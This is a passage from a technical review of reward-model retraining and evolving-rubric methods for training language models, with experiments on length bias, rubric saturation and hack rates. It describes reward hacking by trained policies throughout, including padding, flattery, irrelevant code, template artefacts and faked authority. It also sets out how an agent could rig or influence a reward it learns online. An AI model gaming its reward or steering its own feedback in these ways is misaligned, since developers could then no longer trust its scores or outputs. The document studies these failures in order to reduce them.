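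Other methods rely on the two models' own outputs and scores. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model with feedback from the policy's changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model during reinforcement learning, using the policy's responses and the scores they received. A simpler method it uses for comparison trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response in each group over the lowest-scoring one. If the reward model already favours long answers, the highest-scoring response will tend to be long, so this training would make the bias worse. Correcting a bias of this kind requires feedback from outside the loop, such as a rater's judgement or a rule, that contradicts the reward model's scores.

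Retraining can fail even when developers know which behaviours they want to remove. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues reported that retraining their reward model on the faults they had found did not prevent reward hacking. Adding their evolving penalties led to better responses than using the reward model alone, whether or not it had been retrained. This may be because a penalty of 0.5 lowers the reward for a detected fault by exactly 0.5, whereas the effect of new comparisons depends on how the reward model generalises from them. However, the penalties require a judge to check every rollout, and the judge can act only after a fault has appeared.

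### Length growth that retraining does not fix

Training against a reward model can make answers much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO with a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons corrects this only if the reward model overvalues length and the raters do not.

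*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes human raters as disproportionately favouring longer outputs. If raters prefer an 800-word answer to an equally good one of 400 words, each retraining confirms the reward model's bias towards length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that chatbots gained from reinforcement learning. The experiments by Gao and Wolf cannot detect rater bias because they define the rater's choices as correct.

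Outputs can grow longer even when the reward does not favour length, because GRPO itself has a length bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tracked the lengths of correct and incorrect answers separately while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Incorrect answers grew longer, while correct ones stayed about the same length. Addressing this bias means changing the algorithm rather than retraining the reward model.

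Developers can test a reward model for length bias by having a language model rewrite a solution at two or three times the length without changing the answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used such rewritten solutions to school mathematics problems to measure how often five reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. An older model, DeBERTa, did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose but only 49.5% when it was concise. The other four had the opposite bias. One, from the Allen Institute for AI, preferred the correct solution 56.2% of the time when it was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise, so a standard penalty on length would have made its bias worse.

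Because length is easy to measure, developers can also correct it directly. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* introduces a method that rescales rewards within each group to discourage needless length. With this method, Qwen3-8B's benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer grew by only seven tokens. However, correcting length may leave other exploits in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and found that a length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

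### When the policy can influence its own reward

Retraining the reward model on current outputs lets the policy's behaviour affect how its later outputs are rewarded. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) showed that an agent that learns its reward function while optimising it may gain by influencing what it learns. The paper defined two conditions that limit this influence.

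A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choices cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward function, and the agent's experience only reveals those facts:

**probability of a reward function, given the agent's experience = sum over possible worlds of (its probability in that world × the probability of that world, given the experience)**

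Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. The paper's example is a child who asks one parent or the other whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows the answer. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10, and success as a doctor brings 1.

| What the parents would answer | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
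|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | None | Yes | Yes |
| Each answers at random, independently | Decides the career when they disagree, but the chance of "banker" is always 50% | Yes | No |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | Decides the career | No | No |

In the last case, a child who maximises reward asks the mother. The child still asks her if doing so loses 1 point whichever career follows, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though her answer was never in doubt. In a small simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking either. As long as it remained uncertain, it could collect the banker's money and count half of its value, for an apparent reward of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward, it earned −0.1.

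An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the reward when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

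A reward fixed before training meets both conditions, and so does a reward model fitted once to the starting model's outputs. Retraining on current outputs generally meets neither, because the policy determines which responses raters see. It would come close if the raters applied a stable standard and the reward model had the capacity and data to learn it, since any broad sample of outputs would then lead to the same reward. Reweighting old comparisons also generally fails, because the weights depend on the current policy. Training on live users' reactions, as Cursor does, generally fails too. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". This would include a process in which people add penalties for newly discovered faults.

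They propose rewarding the agent according to what it would have learned if it had followed some default policy. For a language model, this could mean collecting comparisons only from a frozen copy. The policy being trained could not then influence the comparisons, but the reward model would again lack data on that policy's current outputs, which is the problem retraining was meant to solve.

The risk depends on how training assigns credit. Armstrong's agent values an action partly for its effect on the agent's eventual reward function. GRPO scores a rollout with the current reward model and gives it no credit for making a later one more lenient, so ordinary retraining creates no direct incentive to steer later reward models. Ibarz's agents trained in a loop that generally fails both conditions, yet persistent reward hacking appeared only when the feedback was frozen. The incentive does arise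 when a single rollout includes both the feedback and the reward based on it. For example, an agent that asks a user what to do and is rewarded for doing it can score better by wording the question so that the user chooses the easier task.

A policy can also shift its reward without any such incentive. If raters are susceptible to flattery, they prefer the flattering response in some pairs, and the refitted reward model scores flattery higher. The policy then produces more flattering responses, which gives raters more of them to prefer in the next round of comparisons.

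## Writing new criteria from the model's own outputs

When developers retrain a reward model, its scores can change for any output, and nobody can tell from its parameters which faults it now penalises. A rubric is a list of sentences, so developers can correct it one sentence at a time and see what each correction covers. A language model can also write these sentences during training, after reading the policy's latest rollouts.

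Two teams published methods for this in autumn 2025. In DR Tulu, the language model compares current rollouts with one another. In OnlineRubrics, from Scale AI, it compares them with responses from an earlier version of the policy.

### How DR Tulu's rubrics change

Shao and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. They used it to train DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. Each training prompt has its own rubric, with persistent criteria that stay for the whole run and evolving criteria that are added and removed during training.

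The persistent criteria come from a search before training. For most prompts, the team retrieved the top ten results for the question and had a language model list what a good answer must contain. (About 4,000 of the 9,000 prompts came with rubrics, which the team reused.) During training, the following happens at each step for every prompt in the batch:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts, searching for information as it goes.
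2. A generator, GPT-4.1, reads the prompt, the rollouts with their search results, and the current rubric. It writes up to five new criteria, or none if the rubric already covers the differences between the rollouts.
3. A judge, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, scores each rollout on the old and new criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The training program calculates the standard deviation of the eight scores on each evolving criterion. It deletes criteria with a standard deviation of zero and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the highest values.

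A new positive criterion rewards a strength or a piece of information that the rubric did not yet cover. In their announcement of DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues list faults that new negative criteria can penalise, such as copying retrieved text, padding an answer with irrelevant material to make it look thorough, and citing many sources without connecting them. The generator's instructions limit negative criteria to active mistakes rather than missing strengths. They also forbid writing the same criterion twice, once as a strength and once as a fault.

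The new criteria take effect in the same training step that produced them, so a rollout that reveals a fault can lose reward for it. Retraining a reward model, by contrast, usually affects only later rollouts.

The generator also has what all eight rollouts found, which the policy lacked when it wrote any single answer. It can therefore check a claim in one answer against a document that only another rollout retrieved, which makes its criteria more specific. Shao and colleagues counted a criterion as specific if it states what an answer should contain, such as the names of two benchmarks, rather than only naming a topic, such as "benchmarks". Only 22% of the criteria that a model wrote without searching were specific, compared with 56% of the persistent criteria and 52% of the evolving ones. Vague criteria are easier to exploit because a judge may give credit for a passing mention or an invented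 fact.

Pruning keeps the number of criteria from growing continually, which limits how many verdicts the judge has to give. With five persistent criteria, five surviving evolving ones and five new ones, the judge gives 120 verdicts per prompt, and each step covers 32 prompts.

The main run lasted 4,000 steps and went through the prompts 14.5 times, so each prompt came up about every 275 steps. A criterion written for one prompt does not change the rubric for any other. If the same fault appears across thousands of prompts, the generator has to write a separate criterion against it for each one. Training on one prompt's criterion can still correct the fault on others, because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt.

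### How a negative rubric reverses a ranking

Suppose the rubric for a survey paper has three criteria, each with a weight of 1. A clean answer earns 2 of the 3 points. Another answer covers slightly more and earns 2.5, but it contains irrelevant Python code. The generator then adds a negative criterion against irrelevant code, with a weight of −1.

| Answer | Points from positive criteria | Score before the negative rubric | Score after it |
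|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| With code | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

DR Tulu's formula divides by the positive weights only, so the denominator stays at 3 and including code lowers an answer's score by a third of the maximum. If four of the eight rollouts contain code and four do not, the group advantage of the answers with code changes from +1 to −1, and the update makes code less common instead of more common.

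The average score in this group falls from 0.75 to 0.58, although the policy has not changed. A falling reward curve can therefore mean that the criteria have become stricter, and developers need a separate test with fixed criteria to tell whether the model is improving. Training reward can be misleading even when the rubric is stable. When Shao and colleagues compared runs, the models with the highest training reward were not necessarily the best on outside benchmarks. They suspect that some models had learned the preferences of the judge used in training.

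A negative rubric has to outweigh the faulty answer's advantage, just as a penalty has to be larger than D. Here the answer with code led by half a point, so a weight of −1 was enough. If it had earned all 3 points and the clean answer only 1.5, it would still have led by 0.67 to 0.50 after the penalty. DR Tulu's generator returns a title and a description for each criterion but no weight, so it cannot set a larger penalty for a fault that comes with a large advantage.

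### Python code in a survey paper

Shao and colleagues tested the method on a fault they had not anticipated. They trained Qwen3-8B, the model from which they built DR Tulu, on many repetitions of a single prompt, which asked for a comprehensive survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation and its latest progress. The model could not use search tools and had to answer from memory.

The initial rubric's only criterion was that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique. The team chose this rubric as a simple example of one that leaves too much out. One run used only this rubric, and the other also used evolving criteria.

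Some of the rollouts contained Python, a habit Qwen models had already shown in mathematics. In the example the team printed, the model seems to have confused a literature survey with a survey of people. Its program loads a file called "survey_raw.csv", removes duplicates and cleans the text of the "responses". It then measures how similar the responses are and finds those that best match a question about the latest progress in the field. A closing paragraph describes the code as creating a survey about retrieval-augmented generation.

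The fixed rubric did not penalise any of this. If answers with code named the founding paper less often than answers in prose, training would make code rarer for a while. But once nearly every answer named the paper, the rollouts would score the same and training would no longer reduce the use of code. A program plus one sentence naming the paper would get full marks.

In the other run, the generator compared the rollouts and wrote negative rubrics that penalised irrelevant code. Its general instructions didn't mention code, and their only example of a negative rubric was about confusing correlation with causation. During training, fewer responses contained code than in the run with the fixed rubric.

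This is direct evidence that criteria written during training can reduce an artefact that nobody anticipated. It comes from one prompt and two runs, and Shao and colleagues call it a toy case study. The conditions also made the artefact easier to correct. With only one prompt, the generator could revise the same rubric at every step instead of once every 275 steps. The artefact was also obvious to any reader and appeared in only some rollouts.

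The small rubric may also have made the penalty unusually strong. With one positive criterion of weight 1 and a negative rubric of weight −1, code would cancel all the credit for naming the paper. In a rubric with ten positive criteria, the same fault would lower the score by a tenth of the maximum, and differences on the other criteria could outweigh it. The run with evolving criteria could also add positive ones, such as discussing a recent development, and these may have favoured prose. To isolate the effect of the negative rubrics, developers would need a third run that allowed only positive additions.

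### After the fault disappears

DR Tulu's pruning rule can delete a rubric that is needed again later. Once none of the eight rollouts contains code, they all get the same score on the negative rubric that penalises it. The standard deviation of those scores is zero, so the program deletes the rubric. This has no immediate effect, because the rubric had already stopped affecting training. But if code returns, the generator has to write the rubric again.

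The rubric can lose a criterion long before the behaviour has disappeared. If 5% of the policy's answers contain code, a group of eight answers has no code 66% of the time, so the criterion will probably be missing the next time the prompt comes up. At 20%, the chance of a group without code is still 17%.

Rewriting works well if the generator is reliable, because the generator reads each group before the judge scores it. In the example above, an answer with code leads by 0.17 when the rubric lacks the negative criterion and trails by 0.17 when the rubric includes it. If the generator writes the criterion in only half the groups where code appears, the two effects cancel and answers with code stop becoming less common. If it missed the fault more often than that, code would spread again.

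Keeping only the five criteria whose verdicts have the highest standard deviation can also exclude criteria against rare faults. If one rollout in eight has a fault, the standard deviation of the verdicts is 0.33. A positive criterion that half the rollouts meet has a standard deviation of 0.50, so five such criteria would displace the one against the fault. The ranking depends only on how evenly each criterion divides the rollouts, so a serious fault gets no extra weight.

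The rule also treats complete failure like complete success, because the standard deviation is again zero if all eight rollouts contain code. The generator is unlikely to write a criterion in that case anyway, since its instructions exclude anything that applies equally to all responses. A developer who already knows about a fault could avoid these gaps by adding a negative rubric to the persistent criteria, which the program never prunes. *RARE* (2026) instead replaces saturated criteria with checks of the quality differences that remain.

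DR Tulu's main run shows that a behaviour can get worse after its reward is removed. Besides the rubric score, the team rewarded citations that supported the claims they were attached to. They switched this reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and checking citations slowed training considerably. Citation performance later dropped, and they switched the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000. They had also split a run into one branch with the citation reward and one without it, and the two performed comparably, so the decline may have been too slow, or too specific to citations, to show up in that comparison.

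### Comparing the policy with an earlier version

Rezaei and colleagues' OnlineRubrics method starts from rubrics written by people or by a language model. These rubrics can miss strengths in an answer, as one of the team's examples shows. The prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks. One also includes an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid, while the other notes that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the team considers a strength that the rubric doesn't reward.

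At each training step, the method extends the rubric for each prompt like this:

1. The current policy writes eight responses, and a control policy writes eight more.
2. An extractor, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs, one from each policy. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into criteria with weights.
3. A second request merges criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight.
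4. A grader scores the current policy's responses on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

As written, the algorithm starts each step with an empty list of new criteria, so none carry over. The extractor has to find a recurring fault again each time, much as DR Tulu's generator does after pruning. *EvoRubrics* (2026) includes a comparison method that instead draws criteria from pairs of responses and adds them to a growing pool.

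The control policy can be the model from before reinforcement learning or the policy from the previous step. The choice affects which habits the extractor has a chance to see. A pair of responses reveals a trait only if one has it and the other lacks it. If a share p of current responses and a share c of control responses have the trait, the chance that a pair differs is p(1 − c) + c(1 − p). The next table gives the chance that at least one of eight pairs differs, and the chance that eight current rollouts compared with one another include both kinds:

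| Trait's frequency before training and now | Eight current rollouts | Eight pairs with the original model | Eight pairs with the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, now 20% | 83% | 85% | 95% |
| 2%, now 98% | 15% | Nearly 100% | 27% |
| 98%, still 98% | 15% | 27% | 27% |

The original model is by far the best control for a habit that training has made nearly universal. It is much less useful for a habit the policy had from the start, like Python in Qwen's answers. Once the fault is found, a new criterion, like a penalty, can correct it only through groups that contain responses both with and without it. If 98% of current responses have the fault, only 28% of groups of 16 contain both kinds.

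The extractor's instructions are to look for reward hacking, likened to following the letter of the law but not its spirit, and for changes of language that might confuse the grader. For a chemistry prompt about a synthesis from glyoxal, the extractor wrote a criterion with a weight of 3 requiring the whole answer to stay in one language. This is less impressive than DR Tulu's criteria against code, because the instructions had already named the fault.

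All the new criteria have positive weights, even those that concern a fault. The extractor words these as the absence of the fault, for example by requiring that a response avoid irrelevant code. In the survey example, the clean answer then gets 3 of 4 points (0.75) and the answer with code gets 2.5 of 4 (about 0.63). The gap is still half a point. It is a smaller share of the maximum score, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels that difference, so the advantages are the same as with a negative rubric. The wording can still affect the verdicts, because a grader has to mark "avoids code" as present when code is absent. Rezaei and colleagues explain this to the grader with examples about strawberries and apples. They require positive weights only for new criteria, and some of the original expert rubrics subtract up to 10 points for an error.

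### How missing criteria distort an update

Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a mathematical bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. Training follows the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the expected reward fastest. A rubric with missing criteria gives a different gradient from the true reward, and the bound limits the distance between the two:

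**gradient error ≤ √(mean squared length of the gradient of the log-probability) × sum of the missing weights, ignoring signs**

The first factor measures how strongly the probability of a response depends on the policy's parameters. If the rubric lacks one criterion with a weight of 3 and another with a weight of −2, the second factor is 5. Adding the criterion with a weight of −2, which penalises a fault, reduces the second factor to 3.

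The proof begins with the part of the true reward that the rubric leaves out. The gradient error is the average, over responses, of this missing reward multiplied by the gradient of the response's log-probability. Subtracting a constant from the missing reward does not change the result, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the error to the first factor times the standard deviation of the missing reward, which cannot exceed the sum of the missing weights. (It cannot exceed even half that sum, because no quantity has a standard deviation larger than half its range. The bound could therefore be twice as tight.)

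The standard deviation is more informative than the final bound. A missing criterion with a weight of −5 adds 5 to the bound however common the fault is. Its standard deviation is 2.5 if half of all responses have the fault, but only about 0.5 if one in a hundred does. If every response has the fault, the standard deviation is zero and the omission does not affect the gradient, although users would see the fault in every answer.

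Lowering the bound also does not guarantee a smaller error. Suppose the true reward gives 2 points for worked examples and subtracts 2 for padding, and the policy's responses always have both or neither. If the rubric omits both criteria, their effects cancel and the gradient error is zero. If an extractor then adds only the criterion for examples, the bound falls from 4 to 2, but the actual error rises above zero because the rubric now rewards padded responses that the true reward would not favour.

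The bound also assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true reward and has the right weight, but an extractor can get this wrong. In the carbon dioxide example, a criterion based on the supposed strength would reward a false statement, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. OnlineRubrics has no search step that could catch such a mistake. In DR Tulu's analysis, 94% of the checkable claims in criteria written without a search were correct, compared with 100% of those in the evolving criteria.

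The bound also doesn't account for grading errors. Rezaei and colleagues had people grade several responses to each of 500 general and 500 expert prompts, then compared these grades with those from various language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.81 on the general prompts and 0.77 on the expert ones. Each new criterion is another chance for the grader to make a mistake. The bound is also for a single plain gradient step, without GRPO's clipping or division by the standard deviation. Rezaei and colleagues present it as a reason to add missing criteria and do not claim that their method finds all of them.

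### Measured effects on quality

When Shao and colleagues trained with only the persistent criteria, the average score on three research benchmarks was up to 2 points lower than with evolving criteria included, and the gap widened as training went on. The full run raised that average by about 12 points, from 49.8 to 62.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on changing the rubric. Both kinds of rubric did better than random rewards, a necessary check because Qwen models can improve on rewards that carry no information.

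The initial criteria also mattered. In runs of 500 steps without evolving criteria, rubrics based on a search did best. When a single general rubric asked for comprehensive, thorough, factual and coherent reports on all prompts, the model scored lower than it had before reinforcement learning.

The method does not need a generator much stronger than the policy. When Qwen3-8B replaced both GPT models as generator and judge, 1,000 steps of training raised the average on four benchmarks by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. A generator that shares the policy's origins might be less likely to flag the policy's habits as faults, but benchmark averages don't measure this.

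Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and 1,864 expert ones in science and mathematics. They compared OnlineRubrics with five alternatives. Two of these, an overall score from a judge without a rubric and rubrics written by a language model, did worse than human-written rubrics on most measures. The other three used the human-written rubrics, either alone, with the same universal requirements added to every prompt, or with criteria that the extractor wrote from single responses. The first three results columns below cover general instruction-following, and the last three cover training on the expert rubrics:

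| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Expert rubric score | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| With universal requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 39.7 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
| With criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
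| OnlineRubrics, original model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a comparison model. GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K measure the percentage of science and mathematics questions answered correctly. The largest improvement over human-written rubrics is on AlpacaEval, from 46.4 to 55.0. The paper's text attributes this result to the variant that uses the original model as the control, but its table lists it under the variant that uses the previous policy.

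Much of that improvement may reflect longer answers. AlpacaEval's adjusted score, which corrects for the judge's preference for length, rose only from 28.0 to 30.4 for the same variant. Human-written rubrics alone raised the unadjusted score by 16.4 points over the original model, while the adjusted score fell slightly. New criteria tend to ask for more content, and each one can favour longer answers. The extractor did write some criteria to counter this, including one requiring responses to avoid over-specification and over-enumeration.

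Universal requirements performed worse than OnlineRubrics on almost every measure, although on GSM8K they scored 0.1 points above the variant that used the original model as control. Criteria written from single responses came close to OnlineRubrics on the expert rubric score, but training with them lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K below that of the untrained model. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the advantage of OnlineRubrics to comparing pairs of responses, but their single responses came from the original model, so the extractor was never given responses from the current policy. The advantage could come from comparing responses, from using current ones, or from both.

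None of these measurements shows how often a particular artefact occurred. Rezaei and colleagues used a language model to sort the new criteria by theme, and about 7.7% of the samples fell under a heading covering holistic evaluation and preventing gaming of the rubric. That figure describes what the extractor wrote and does not show how much, if at all, the policy's behaviour changed in response. Counting language switches at the beginning and end of training would have been easy and would have tested the method on a fault named in its instructions.

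Developers could avoid repeated comparisons if they could collect the criteria in one run and use the finished rubric from the start of the next. *MetaRubric* (2026) tested this with another method that revises rubrics during training. Using the final rubric alone recovered only 5.0% of the gain on one benchmark and 20.7% on another.

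## Keeping changing criteria informative and stable

*MetaRubric*'s results suggest that developers may have to keep changing the criteria throughout a run. A change can fix the wrong part of the reward, come too late or undo an earlier correction. If a trained model writes the criteria, that model can also learn unwanted behaviours. Six systems from 2026 address these problems.

### Faults that a new criterion does not remove

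A negative rubric can be too weak to outweigh a faulty answer's other strengths, as in the survey example. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of scoring 20 answers that faked authority, for example with invented statistics. The answers averaged 0.71 from a judge that rated quality on a continuous scale and 0.96 from a checklist of requirements, but only 0.42 from a judge that started from full marks and deducted points for flaws.

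EvoRS can change both the criteria and how the reward is calculated. Every five training steps, a designer agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reads recent rollouts and the score from each part of the reward. It proposes several changes and tests them on the same rollouts. It adopts a change only if the change corrects the fault, leaves clean answers' scores intact and still gives different scores to different answers to the same prompt.

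By step 15 of a run on writing tasks, the reward averaged two scores, one for criteria shared by all prompts and one for criteria specific to each prompt. The agent found many answers with word-count tags, unfilled placeholders or leftover template text, and several of them still earned high rewards. It added a separate score for such artefacts and multiplied the rest of the reward by it:

**reward = quality score × artefact score**

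The artefact score is at most 1, so it can only lower the reward. Here is an invented comparison with a simpler repair, which adds a seventh criterion against template text to a rubric of six equally weighted ones:

| Answer | Average on six criteria | With a seventh criterion | With an artefact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains template text | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Clean | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

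The faulty answer scores 0 on the seventh criterion and the clean one scores 1, but the faulty answer still ranks higher. An artefact score of 0.5 reverses the ranking.

The multiplier works only if the judge detects the artefact. The agent adjusted the judge at step 20 because it was missing too many cases. At step 55, the agent added a rule for bracketed placeholders because some answers containing them still had perfect artefact scores. It rejected a stricter penalty for mixed writing systems at step 60, after the test showed that the penalty triggered erratically and lowered the scores of ordinary technical answers.

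### Hack rates with and without the repairs

Li and colleagues measured how often faults occurred. Before comparing methods, they drew up a list of faults from the untrained model's outputs, which they kept from the designer agent. For writing, they counted three patterns as hacks: faked authority, claims that the answer meets its own requirements, and pursuit of one visible feature, such as length, at the expense of the task. They counted placeholders, template text and answers that were the wrong kind of document separately, as coverage failures. A language model then labelled the outputs without being told which method had produced them.

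| Training reward | Writing: hack rate | Writing: coverage failures | Role-play: hack rate per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.7% | 27.8% | 6.06% |
| One fixed rubric for all prompts | 13.8% | 21.8% | 7.43% |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 14.7% | 29.5% | 8.52% |
| DR Tulu's evolving rubrics | 11.0% | 23.9% | 9.58% |
| EvoRS | 6.5% | 19.9% | 5.25% |

EvoRS was the only method in the table that reduced hacking below the untrained model's rate. The result for placeholders is less impressive because they are a type of coverage failure, and one fixed rubric achieved about three quarters of EvoRS's reduction in those failures.

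Another comparison leaves it unclear whether the reward had to change during training. When the team trained a new model with EvoRS's final reward from the first step, the writing hack rate was 5.4%, lower than the 6.5% with the changing reward. In role-play the final reward did worse, at 7.17% against 5.25%, and overall quality fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

The labels come from a language model, but people who labelled 60 outputs agreed with it on 90% of them. Counting repeated sentences in the role-play dialogues does not require a language model. Repeats made up 7.0% of sentences before training, compared with 15.8% after training with a fixed rubric for each prompt, 23.1% with DR Tulu's method and 1.1% with EvoRS.

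### Deciding when to update

Criteria also need changing when they become saturated, meaning that all rollouts score the same on them. In EvoRS's tests of scoring methods, a checklist gave every rollout in a group the same score in 19% of groups before training. After 120 steps of training with a fixed rubric for each prompt, this rose to 53%.

Rubrics can be updated on a fixed schedule, but this does not always keep them informative. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, trained a single model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics, switching between the two tasks every 50 steps. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, ran this kind of schedule and checked the same 100 prompts at intervals. All eight answers to a prompt tied on 32% of prompts at step 200, 27% at step 600 and 44% at step 1,000.

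Their own system, RACE, switches from training the policy to training the rubric generator when it detects persistent saturation. It counts a group of answers as saturated if their scores have a high average and a standard deviation of at most 0.06, and it switches when the smoothed share of such groups reaches a threshold, initially 40%. It returns to training the policy once the generator's reward has almost stopped improving from one five-step window to the next. RACE adjusts the thresholds for both switches during the run to keep the phases near 25 and 12 steps.

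Tied scores may mean that the rubric has failed or that the answers really are alike. RACE also measures how varied the answers are in wording and meaning. If the answers are nearly identical, it leaves the group out of the policy update. If the answers vary but their scores do not, it also saves the group as training material for the generator.

After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. A version that kept RACE's sorting of groups but switched every 50 steps also averaged 71.3, which suggests that the timing matters. Sorting matters too, since the average fell to 70.8 when the policy trained on every group. RACE kept saturation from getting worse, but 24.5% of groups still had no differences in score, and in over 95% of those every answer scored at least 0.8.

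### Replacing only what has saturated

*RARE* uses a narrower rule, which can replace a criterion only if all eight answers get full marks on it. DR Tulu's pruning rule would delete a criterion that every answer fails, but *RARE* keeps it because it may describe something the policy hasn't learned yet. GPT-5.4 compares the answers and writes up to three replacements, and the judge rescores the same answers before the policy is updated.

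The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write video scripts. In one group, all eight scripts included everything the user had requested, so the criterion that checked for this no longer distinguished between them. It was replaced with a criterion that checked whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script explained its clues and kept full marks. Another got zero because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained.

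The researchers compared replacement criteria that reward a strength with ones that penalise a fault. Fault-based criteria restored differences in score in 78.2% of updates, against 67.5% for strength-based ones. When the prompt came up in the second pass through the data, 24.5% of fault-based criteria were saturated again, compared with 34.1% of strength-based ones. Script quality averaged 71.98 with fixed rubrics, 73.96 with strength-based replacements and 75.80 with fault-based ones.

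These comparisons cover whole training runs, in which the policies soon produce different outputs. To isolate the effect of a single revision, the researchers copied a partly trained model and continued training one copy with the old rubric and the other with a revised one. Both copies kept the same optimiser state, random state and order of prompts. They ran this test once for each of three types of video. On average, the copy trained with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after five steps and 0.79 points higher after 20.

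This is unusually direct evidence that changing criteria during training improves later outputs. But the test used a different version of *RARE*, in which all prompts for one type of video share a rubric and revisions also cover criteria that are too difficult. That version gained only 1.08 points over a fixed rubric across the full runs. GPT-5.4 wrote the revisions and also graded the scripts, though it graded them on a separate set of fixed metrics.

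Saturation is easy to misjudge in small groups. When the researchers looked at only four of the eight scores, criteria appeared saturated in 13.2% of cases even though at least one of the other answers had lost marks. With six scores, the rate fell to 4.7%. Developers who use small groups could avoid replacing some criteria too early by requiring full marks on two successive visits to a prompt.

### Keeping a record of earlier changes

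An updater that uses only the latest answers can keep reversing its own changes. For example, if answers lack detail, it might add a criterion for more detail. The answers then get longer, so it adds a criterion for brevity. When they lack detail again, it adds another criterion for more detail. A record of earlier edits would show that a different correction is needed.

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) stores such a record throughout training. A language model analyses each rollout for signs of reward hacking and for flaws in the rubric that may have encouraged them. Another model combines these analyses into a summary of the step. Before each update, the system retrieves the last four summaries and searches the whole record for similar problems and past attempts to fix them. The model that updates the rubric then corrects a fault, raises the standard on criteria that the policy has mastered,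 or leaves the rubric alone if training is healthy. It stores its decision and reasons for use in later updates.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without this memory. When all prompts shared one rubric, memory raised accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond science questions from 39.2% to 41.1%, and the score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 33.8 to 35.6. Wu and colleagues also report that memory reduced edits that reversed one another, and that updating every two steps was slightly better than updating every step on several benchmarks.

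Once a run has produced a good rubric, the changes themselves may add little. The table compares the first rubric, the last one and the changing one, each used to train from the same starting model:

| Rubric used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rubric, kept fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Final rubric, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
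| Rubric updated with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

The final rubric recovered nearly all the improvement, falling short by 0.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is less than the variation between repeated evaluations of one trained model. This contradicts the results from *MetaRubric* and from EvoRS's role-play task, where a finished reward worked poorly when used from the start of training. The experiments differ in their tasks, models and methods of revision, so there is no clear explanation yet. A developer still has to complete one adaptive run to obtain the final rubric.

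### Training the model that writes the criteria

DR Tulu and EvoRS use an outside model to propose changes to the criteria. Developers can instead train the rubric generator alongside the policy, but the generator then has its own reward, which may also omit something developers care about.

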